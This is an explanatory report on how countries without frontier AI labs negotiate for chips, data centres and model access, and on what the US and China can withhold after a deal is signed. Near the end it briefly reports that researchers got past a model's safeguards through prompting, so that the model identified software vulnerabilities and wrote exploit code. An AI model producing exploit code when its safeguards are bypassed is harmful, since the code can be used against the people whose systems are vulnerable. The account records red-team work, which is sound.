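# The bargaining power of countries without frontier AI labs in deals over AI access and data centres

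## What do countries without a frontier lab negotiate for, and with whom?

Most countries have no company that builds the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments, firms and universities get it from abroad. They negotiate the terms with a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, and with the US and Chinese governments, which control what those companies may export. They negotiate for access to AI models, the specialised chips that run them and the data centres that house the chips. A government can sign early on the first terms it is offered or hold out for better ones, and much of the debate about these deals is over which serves a country better.

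A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A single model can write software, translate text or summarise a contract. Building and running these models takes *compute*, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. *Training* builds a model and is a one-off cost, which was more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress. *Inference* runs the finished model each time somebody uses it, so its cost grows with the number of users. It could eventually take more compute than training.

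A *late-adopting state* is a country that hosts no developer of frontier models and must obtain them, and usually the chips, from abroad, even if its people use AI every day. To decide which countries belong in this group, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) borrows a threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training compute below the threshold. The test is rough because compute is not the same as capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly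 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Still, the test groups France with Kenya and Brazil, which seems right for bargaining over the strongest models.

A *supplier state* is a government with legal power over frontier models or advanced chips, in practice the United States and China. Its main instrument is the *export licence*, which is permission to send chips, software or model access to a foreign party. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for example, advanced American chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless they are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

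The last term, *outside option*, comes from bargaining theory and means what a party gets if the negotiation fails. The better it is, the better the terms that party can demand. For most late-adopting states the outside option is to rent compute over the internet. Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a language model for African languages, has no computing power nearby and rents from data centres on other continents. Its staff cram their work into the morning, when American programmers are asleep and data moves faster, according to a 2025 New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried. This is a poor outside option, though a real one. A government that could rent on better terms, or buy from a second supplier, would have less to fear from a failed negotiation.

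### How concentrated supply is

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The Chinese figure is probably the less certain one, because Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

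AI capacity is similarly concentrated when measured by electricity instead of chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that identified AI data centres had 13.8 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. It projects that in 2030 the United States will have 73% and the ten largest national markets together 93%, leaving about 7% for all other countries. China's projected share is only about 5%, perhaps partly because the researchers could count only the sites they could identify as AI-oriented.

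Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of Oxford University used the customer websites of nine large cloud companies, six of them American or Chinese, to record where each offered AI computing at the end of 2024. They found AI computing hubs in 32 countries, as the NZ Herald reported, and none in more than 150 others. The method misses university machines and smaller local operators, and a new count would probably be higher after two more years of building. American firms ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six. Outside their home countries, American firms had 63 and Chinese firms 19. All but three of those 19 ran on Nvidia chips, which the Chinese firms had bought before US restrictions, so a country that turned to a Chinese cloud company to avoid depending on the United States usually still got American chips at the time.

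Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

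Renting does less to make access to computing power more equal than one might expect. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and that high-income countries bought 84% of US exports in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries bought almost none.

Having a data centre inside its borders does not by itself give a government a say over it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the positions in the AI supply chain that a country holds through companies headquartered there from those it holds because the work happens on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. They argue that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of the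 work is enough on its own to establish government control.

### Siting, access and capacity

The agreements that late-adopting states sign deal with three matters.

- A *siting deal* settles where a data centre is built. In Malaysia, as Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe, American and Chinese technology companies are putting billions of dollars into enormous data centres that strain local resources.
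- An *access deal* settles who may use a model and on what terms. Some of OpenAI's agreements with governments involve software only, and set conditions for deploying its existing products or adapting them with local partners.
- A *capacity deal* settles what skills, compute or ownership stay in the country. Cassava, a company that the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa founded, negotiated directly with Nvidia for chips to put in its own African data centres.

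In practice, deals usually combine these. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). (US government documents of late 2026 write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people still write AI.) Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, which is a capacity deal. Up to 200,000, two thirds of the maximum, are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, which is a siting deal. Both parts carry security conditions on physical and remote access and on checking who the customers are. The department presents the deal as a sequel to a 2025 economic partnership, worth at least $1.2 trillion, that includes direct investment in the United States. The announcement contains no term on access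 to models, so Qatar would presumably have to negotiate that with the developers.

One reason sellers tie AI access to data centres is commercial. Anton Leicht argues in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that software alone gives a seller a weak hold on a customer, because it is still unclear how costly it will be to switch models, whereas a country that buys a data centre is largely stuck with it. The seller can require by contract that the data centre run only its models, or get much the same result by supplying hardware that runs them especially well. Leicht sorts deals by how much compute comes with them. Stargate UAE ranks near the top, with enough chips for almost any purpose. Stargate UK is much narrower, with about 20,000 H100-equivalents for specific public-sector uses, and software agreements rank below that.

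The other reason is political. In one deal under the Biden administration, an Emirati company promised to keep out Chinese technology in return for AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. The US government had reason to ask for that promise, which neither Nvidia nor Microsoft would have had much reason to seek on its own.

### The parties and what they want

A minister may announce an agreement with one company, but there are generally several others behind it, and their aims differ.

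Model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) want long-term customers. As rival models become harder to tell apart, a long agreement with a government offers some protection from price competition. It also builds relations with officials who will become more important as AI does. However, most developers cannot deliver a data centre alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. Their promises of local capacity therefore depend on their agreements with the chips' owners.

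These countries usually negotiate with the cloud or data-centre operator, which sees the country as both a site and a market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the New York Times that the company picks locations largely by market need, electricity and skilled labour. Microsoft's partner in its Kenya project is the Emirati company G42, so a Kenyan negotiator faces both American and Gulf interests.

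The chip maker, most often Nvidia, wants more buyers, and it has a particular reason to want governments, because national AI companies in the Gulf, like firms such as Cassava, don't make competing chips. Two of Nvidia's largest customers, Google and Amazon, make their own chips, and Stanford HAI credits them with much of the compute that Nvidia does not supply.

Financiers may be banks, funds or the supplier states themselves. They want to be repaid, but the project's chips need frequent replacement and the host country's next government may view the deal differently. The NZ Herald reported that Beijing has backed loans that help Chinese firms sell data centres and network hardware abroad. The United States lists direct loans, loan guarantees, equity and political risk insurance among its possible forms of support. Political risk insurance compensates an investor for losses caused by acts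 of the host government.

Supplier states want influence and sales, and each wants to keep its rivals out. The stated aims of US policy are to extend the country's lead in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on its adversaries' technology. The US government also wants to keep American chips from reaching Chinese developers, which conflicts with its wish to sell as many as possible. One part of the government may therefore press a host country to buy chips while another reviews the export licence.

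The host country also consists of several parties, which want different things. A digital ministry wants compute for local researchers and firms. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's more advanced AI computing hubs from a converted university room, says that his best students regularly leave for countries where they can get chips. An investment ministry wants jobs and capital. Most of these wishes are described as *sovereignty*, which roughly means a supply of AI that foreigners cannot cut off. Leicht thinks that what developers sell under that name often falls well short of it, since the buyer still depends on them for maintenance and new models.

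The power utility worries that a large data centre will take electricity that households and factories also need. According to the World Bank, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all paused new construction at some point to relieve their grids. Its chapter accepts that a well-planned data centre can bring growth and jobs, but only with affordable power, good networks and a lot of local demand. If that demand never comes, the utility still has to supply the data centre, even though the ministry that signed the deal has already had the benefit of announcing it.

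Leicht says many importing governments do not know what they need. A country might buy a large cluster suited to training and find five years later that its factories need fast inference close to their machines, which the cluster cannot provide. Governments that work out their needs beforehand are also more attractive customers, because developers are too stretched to do this for every country.

### A standard offer: the American AI Exports Program

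Until 2026 countries negotiated these bundles one at a time. The United States now has something closer to a catalogue. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 directed the Department of Commerce to promote exports of the whole American AI "stack", and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules. Groups of companies, each with an American firm in the lead, apply to have a standing package put on a menu that US officials show to foreign buyers. They need not have a buyer in mind. Every package must cover five layers:

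1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. data pipelines and labelling systems;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or public administration.

A buyer does not have to take every layer, and the restrictions are mainly on who supplies them. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware, and the model's owner must normally be at least 51% American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be controlled by one, and the rules also exclude open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Chinese developers. An exception for "national champions" allows a foreign company to be the lead supplier of hardware or models, but only in its own country and only if the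 Secretary of Commerce finds that this serves the American national interest. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, gives the example of Mistral supplying the model in a package for France.

Designation brings help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing. It does not guarantee licence approval or financing, so a country can choose a package and still not get the chips.

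The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by early July 2026. Officials said this was more than they had expected, while former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department designated the first 33 packages on 16 November, under the new name American SI Exports Program. These may not be 33 competing bids, since the rules let one company join several groups. The packages also differ in kind. Salesforce's, for example, runs on the company's own cloud software on US infrastructure, with its own and other firms' models, so in the terms used above it is mostly an access deal. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal with a known buyer, without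 having to cover all five layers.

It is not clear how much the programme changes for a late-adopting state. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. The host would then gain little beyond a slightly faster deal and formal US approval. GPPi raises the possibility that the US government could make access to restricted chips or models conditional on buying American technology at every other layer. A country that wanted only the chips would then have to give up its own choice of cloud, models and applications to get them.

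Under the programme's rules, proposals generally have a stronger case where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A government with a serious Chinese offer is therefore a more attractive customer than one without. GPPi expects much of the programme's effort to go to large markets where Chinese companies already have a sizeable presence, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

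## What can such a country offer, and how much is it worth?

Countries without a frontier lab bring much the same assets to these negotiations: electricity, land and permits, capital, customers, data, minerals or chip-making equipment, and political alignment. An asset's bargaining value depends on how easily the other side could get it elsewhere. Sunshine helps an operator of solar-powered data centres, but dozens of countries have plenty, so the operator need not make concessions to any one of them. A grid connection that will work next year is worth more because it is much rarer.

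### Cheap electricity

Many energy-rich developing countries hope to use cheap electricity to export computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, tests that hope with a trade model covering 85 countries. The model is Ricardian, so countries specialise in whatever they can produce relatively cheaply. Lokshin calibrates each country's costs with data including electricity prices, construction costs and temperature, then adds the costs of selling abroad. Distance adds a cost to inference, because users wait longer for an answer, but not to training, which can happen anywhere. Every foreign sale also carries a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that depends on how much the buyer's country trusts the seller's.

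Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers of computing, even without subsidies. But production costs differ by only 12 to 20% across countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at much the same price everywhere. Small frictions can cancel an advantage of that size. Suppose a firm can buy computing at home for $100 or from a cheaper country for $85. If the firm counts the risk of data-law problems and broken contracts as an extra 20% on the foreign price, that offer effectively costs $102, and the firm buys at home. In the model, mistrust between producers in developing countries and buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all the exports. Lokshin concludes that a lack of institutional credibility holds these countries back. By credibility he means enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, power contracts that investors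 can rely on, access to finance and geopolitical alignment with the buyers.

The part of this result about cost looks solid, since it follows from the worldwide price of chips. The part about trust is less certain, because a sovereignty premium is much harder to measure than a power price and some of the inputs are matters of judgement. The index of grid reliability, for example, combines governance scores with a grade for grid quality that Lokshin assigned. The model is also about selling computing to foreigners, so it has less bearing on a data centre that serves the host's own population, or on one that Microsoft runs for customers who already trust Microsoft. Still, a second World Bank paper, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that institutional quality, policy and risk shape which countries specialise in cloud services,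 alongside classical advantages such as cheap inputs.

Cheap electricity gives a country little bargaining power, because the saving is small and several countries can offer it. Credibility is worth more, but it takes years to build and a minister cannot hand it over in a negotiation.

### Power that is available soon

Operators most want power they can use quickly. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built a financial model of a hypothetical data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) and uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They applied it to ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model estimates the project's value to its owner from projected revenue over twelve years, the cost of equipment, construction,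 electricity, staff and taxes, and the time each country needs to get from project approval to running chips. In the United States, that value is about $10 billion.

The researchers then changed one assumption at a time for the American site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report these losses, among others:

| Change | Value lost over the data centre's life |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
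| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

A year's delay costs the owner more than a doubling of the electricity price would, and a year is easy to lose in many countries. The researchers estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking of countries follows these times closely, with the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last. India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster, and the United States would fall to fifth if it took a year longer.

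These figures are rough, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say, because much of the relevant information is private. Three of their choices matter for late-adopting states. India is the only lower-income country in the sample, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to Kenya or Brazil. The timelines leave out the early stage of finding land and getting planning permission, which makes countries where that stage is slow look better than they should. The owner in the model pays out of its own cash, as Google might. A project funded by loans would probably suffer more from a delay, because interest accumulates before the project earns any revenue.

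Few places can offer power soon. Operators facing a long wait for a grid connection often install gas turbines on site, but large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to need more than 100 gigawatts (GW) worldwide by 2030. Some of the sites that are fastest to bring online have also become riskier because of the war in the Gulf. In a scenario where the conflict drags on, the UAE falls to sixth place, which would improve the position of hosts elsewhere.

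To attract a data centre, a country needs electricity that will be available when the centre opens, not just fuel in the ground. Kazakhstan has a lot of energy, but The Times of Central Asia reports that construction has not begun on its planned 2.6 GW coal plant at Ekibastuz, whose four units are due between 2029 and 2032. That is too late for a company that wants to open in 2028. Trinidad and Tobago has drawn interest as a site partly because, as GZERO Media (2026) explains, training needs abundant electricity more than it needs any particular location. But this also means that a country bidding to host training competes with every other place that has spare power.

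### What a year of delay costs

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a 1 GW data centre at close to $40 billion.

One possible offer is cheaper electricity. A campus that draws 1 GW for about 91% of the year uses 8 million megawatt-hours (MWh). If the host country's electricity is $20 per MWh cheaper than the alternative, the operator saves $160 million a year.

Suppose the campus is finished and the chips have arrived, but the grid connection isn't ready. Assume the chips cost $24 billion, or 60% of the total. This is a cautious figure, since Bank of America analysts, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, attribute about 80% of capital spending to IT equipment, which is mostly chips. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years. With a five-year life, the chips lose $4.8 billion of their value each year, whether or not anyone is using them.

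One idle year therefore costs as much as thirty years of cheaper electricity would save. To offset that loss over the chips' remaining four years, the host would have to cut its electricity price by $150 per MWh, which is more than many industrial customers pay for their power. The conclusion also holds for other chip lifetimes, since the annual loss is $4 billion if the chips last six years and $8 billion if they last three.

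Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an expected delay need not leave them idle. The operator loses income instead. Multiplying the Carnegie estimate for a 100 MW site by ten gives a loss of about $5.4 billion for a year's delay at 1 GW. This is close to the figure for idle chips, although the two measure different things. Both figures depend on strong demand. If the price of AI computing fell sharply, a late opening would cost less and cheap electricity would matter more.

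This favours offering faster connections over tax breaks. India has granted foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save a qualifying 100 MW site more than $500 million. Connecting the same site a year earlier would be worth about as much to the owner, and India would still collect the tax. Lokshin's result also weakens the case for tax breaks, because an investor who doubts a government's word will put little value on a twenty-year promise.

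A country that can connect a site quickly does not need to sell its electricity cheaply. On the Carnegie figures, an operator should be willing to pay at least double the American price of power to open one year sooner. The host could take some of that premium as a higher tariff, as investment in the public grid, or as computing time for its universities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly say that governments able to shorten approvals have a lot of freedom to shape the bargain. This depends on the government actually delivering the connection on time. If it promises one in eighteen months and takes forty, the operator suffers the loss it was paying to avoid.

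### Land and permits

Land on its own is worth little, since it makes up a small part of a data centre's cost and most countries have suitable sites. The permit is worth more because only the host government can issue it. Issuing it quickly also costs the government far less than a tax holiday. France has identified twelve sites where permitting is already complete, and Finland runs its permit procedures in parallel. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, cites Malaysia's Digital Investment Office, which streamlines permits, and Indonesia's single window for approvals.

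These examples also show that a fast procedure is a weak asset, because it is an advantage only until other governments copy it. A shortened review may miss environmental damage, and a hurried connection may strain an old grid. For now, opposition to data centres in the United States keeps up the value of speed elsewhere. Data centres are unpopular in polls there, and legislators in several states, including Virginia, have proposed bills to block new ones. American companies therefore have more reason to hold sites abroad than a comparison of costs would suggest.

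### Capital and customers

Money is the easiest asset for AI companies to get elsewhere. Brookings, the Washington think tank, expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. It judges that no coalition of middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China, such as Canada, South Korea or Brazil) could match that spending. Most late-adopting states cannot offer money at all, because they need the foreign partner to provide it. The exceptions are states with very large investment funds, mainly in the Gulf, and Norway, whose fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers could buy shares in the leading AI companies once these list on the stock market, in return for guarantees of access. A company would have a reason to agree only if it could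 not raise the same sum without giving a guarantee, and at present the large companies can raise it without one.

A big market is much harder to replace, because no other country can supply India's customers. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in a data centre's revenue adds about 8.5% to its value, whereas building in the UAE instead of the United States adds only 3.5%. Strong demand can therefore outweigh a mediocre location, which helps explain why Malaysia, India and Brazil account for most of the foreign investment announced for data centres in emerging markets. Microsoft has committed $17.5 billion to India by 2029, according to Aykut and colleagues.

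A seller can reach most customers over the internet without signing anything with their government. A government can use its market to bargain when it can attach conditions to it, for instance by requiring that certain data stay in the country, steering public contracts, or offering itself as the first large customer. Its position may also improve if sellers need data centres near their users. GZERO Media reports that inference sites need to be close to users because even small delays matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think delays are unimportant for most uses today but will matter for live translation, industrial robots and self-driving cars. If they are right, the pressure to build locally will grow over the next few years.

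India can also take its business elsewhere. Its national translation platform, Bhashini, moved from foreign cloud companies to an Indian one in February 2026 and gained about 40% in performance, according to *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly by the founder of an AI infrastructure company. The move reduced India's dependence on foreign cloud companies but not on Nvidia, whose chips the Indian provider uses. If a country of five million people passed the same data law as India, the large providers might stay away.

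### Data and language

Governments often list data among their assets. Kenya's draft data governance policy is an early attempt to turn national data into economic and geopolitical leverage. The Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* notes that private companies now capture much of the value of such data. Leicht's *When Should Nations Sell Their Data?* argues that service economies in particular may have to treat data as a strategic asset.

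Most data gives a country limited leverage. guywj's blog post *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* distinguishes between stocks and flows of data. A stock is a finished collection, such as an archive of satellite images. Once a developer has trained a model on it, the country has nothing left to withhold. A flow is a continuing supply of new data that the developer will keep needing, but it gives leverage only if one institution controls access to it. Factory sensors constantly produce new readings, for example, but these belong to thousands of firms, and no one can set terms for them all.

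Ukraine meets both conditions. It lets American partners train models on millions of videos from drone combat, but streams the videos instead of handing over copies. Footage from 2023 is much less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025, so the partners have to keep coming back, and a single centre in the defence ministry can change the terms. One public body also has custody of the records of Britain's National Health Service, and patients generate new data every day, but a developer might learn enough from one bulk transfer to do without updates for years. guywj therefore recommends that countries let models query a live database each time they answer a question, which keeps the data in the owner's hands.

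Text in a local language may win a country a better product, because a developer who wants Swahili-speaking users has to make the model work in Swahili. But it is unlikely to win lasting concessions, because developers usually need to acquire the text only once. A country that wants lasting concessions would do better to offer something developers continue to need, such as records of where an AI system fails when a ministry or hospital uses it.

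### Minerals and chip-making equipment

The US government openly links AI to raw materials. It launched Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, as saying at the launch that this century runs on "compute and the minerals that feed it". This gives countries with ore something to offer, but the scarce step is often processing, which China dominates. A buyer who dislikes one mine can look for another, in Australia or Canada for example, but a new processing plant outside China would be hard to replace.

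The input that is hardest to replace comes from the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* uses ASML to test whether such a monopoly gives a government power over the United States. Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the negotiations of 2022 to 2024, in which Washington pressed the Dutch to stop selling China a slightly older type of ASML machine.

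The Dutch seem to have done well at first. They agreed to restrictions in January 2023 but introduced them only in June, and ASML kept shipping until the end of the year. China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. But the two sides had agreed on that timetable in advance, and the Dutch government revoked the licences after American complaints. In October 2023 the United States extended its own law to some of the Dutch machines. Former US officials said they had held back earlier because they valued alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

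Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States, since its light sources come from San Diego and it relies on American patents and design software. He concludes that a country has real leverage only if the other side cannot easily replace the asset, losing it would hurt the other side more than the country itself, and the country can withstand retaliation in other fields such as finance or defence. The Netherlands met the first condition better than almost any country could, but it failed the other two. Interviews about one negotiation cannot show whether this holds for every country, and the Dutch never tried an open threat. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that a lithium mine would give a government more leverage.

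### Political alignment

A country can also offer political alignment, by keeping out technology from the supplier state's rivals, voting with that state or joining its export controls. This has some value to a company, because it makes an export licence more likely and, according to Lokshin, makes foreign customers readier to buy. To the supplier state, alignment can be the main thing the country offers. But the state can fairly easily do without any one country's alignment, unless that country is large, is usefully located or has a real alternative supplier.

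A country can also bargain with its loyalty only once, because a government that has removed its Chinese equipment can no longer threaten to buy more of it. Chatham House, the London think tank, calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access over the long term. It advises governments to write down what each side owes the other, and to keep enough technical skill at home to leave if the terms get worse.

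### Do these countries have any leverage?

Anton Leicht makes the bleakest case. *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers must import frontier AI because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build it, and have no comparable revenue to pay for more. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) adds that they have little influence over the terms. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. By his account, Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. If mutual dependence cannot restrain such a government, the only full protection is a frontier model of one's own, which he estimates would cost a coalition of democracies about $500 billion over four years. The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal.

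He thinks middle powers have something to trade. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recommends "compute-for-access", in which a country builds data centres to ease the labs' shortage of computing power and in return asks for guaranteed access to frontier models, on terms at least as good as those American businesses get.

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, offers the strongest reply. It concedes that ASML alone achieved almost nothing, and proposes that countries pool what they hold: Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Washington could punish one of these countries much more easily than all of them together. The coalition might well fall apart, but so might the one that Leicht's project needs, and trying to bargain together first would cost a tiny fraction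 of $500 billion. If it failed, the governments would at least have learned whether they could stick together before spending the money.

The reply is persuasive about the order in which to try things, but weaker on whether the threat would work. Pooling helps with Dylan's third condition, since a group can withstand more retaliation than one member can. It helps less with the second, because stopping shipments would still ruin the companies that make the equipment. Forethought argues that the threat becomes credible only if the allies are prepared to supply China instead, and admits that this is far outside what their governments would now consider. The proposal also has little to offer Kenya or Argentina, since hardly any late-adopting states own a chokepoint.

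Part of the disagreement disappears once the US government and the companies are considered separately. Leicht is mostly pessimistic about bargaining with the US government, which holds the licences and does not need any particular host, and the evidence from the Dutch case supports him on that. But a company that needs a gigawatt by 2028 has few places to go, and each year of waiting costs it billions. A country with power ready can therefore get real concessions from the company, in money, grid investment or computing time. It is much less likely to get a guarantee of continued access to chips and models, because that depends on Washington and the company has no authority to promise it.

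## What can the supplier states withhold, even after a deal is signed?

A company that signs a deal over chips or model access can deliver only what its government allows. The US government can withdraw that permission after the deal is signed, and even after the data centre has opened. It can withhold chips, a model's weights (the parameters, which amount to the finished model) or access to a model running on someone else's servers. These differ mainly in how soon their loss affects the host country.

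Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the US can still restrict their sale because its "foreign direct product rule" extends export controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology. If shipments stop, installed chips keep working, and the host is affected when it wants to expand or when the equipment wears out after three to six years. Meanwhile, the licence may impose continuing duties. For example, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, began to consider some chip sales to China case by case, it required the recipients to screen their own customers (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026).

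Controls on a model's weights have to work before the file leaves the developer's control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions or modify it, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on servers they control, even when the servers are abroad, so a country can host the data centre without possessing the weights.

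Access to AI models is the easiest thing to withdraw, because users send requests over the internet and get answers back without ever having a copy of the model.

| Point of control | What the supplier state can withhold after signing | When the host feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Further shipments, replacements, approval of new users | After months or years |
| Weights | New versions of the model | When the version it has falls behind |
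| Access to a running model | The model itself | The same day |

### The Diffusion Rule

The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 and later extended them to other countries it considered likely to pass chips on. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace these controls with a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The top tier, eighteen close allies, needed no licences. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a presumption that the US government would approve licences for the middle tier, which contained most of the world, though the rule also capped how much computing power these countries could import. For the bottom tier, which included China, the presumption was refusal. The rule also put model weights under export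 control for the first time, covering closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

Industry and allies placed in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply in full, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came eighteen months later, in November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the special classification for model weights.

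During those eighteen months it was hard to know what the law was. In 2023 BIS had begun requiring a licence for chips going to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, and this requirement later moved into the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the requirement had been in force all along, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*. Data centres that might have received chips without the right licence could go on using and servicing them "until further notice". This was lenient, but it could also remind an operator in Malaysia or Brazil that BIS claims some authority over hardware already installed and paid for.

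### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

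On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters obtained the letter, which cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

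Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, stresses that these customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the law had obliged the provider to stop. It adds that ordinary plans for dealing with an unreliable supplier had not allowed for this. A data centre at home would not have helped, because the letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it. A copy of Fable 5 running in Nairobi for Kenyan users would have needed a licence too.

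Allies noticed the order in which the US eased the controls. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. In practice the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the US government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide, nineteen days after the cut-off. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

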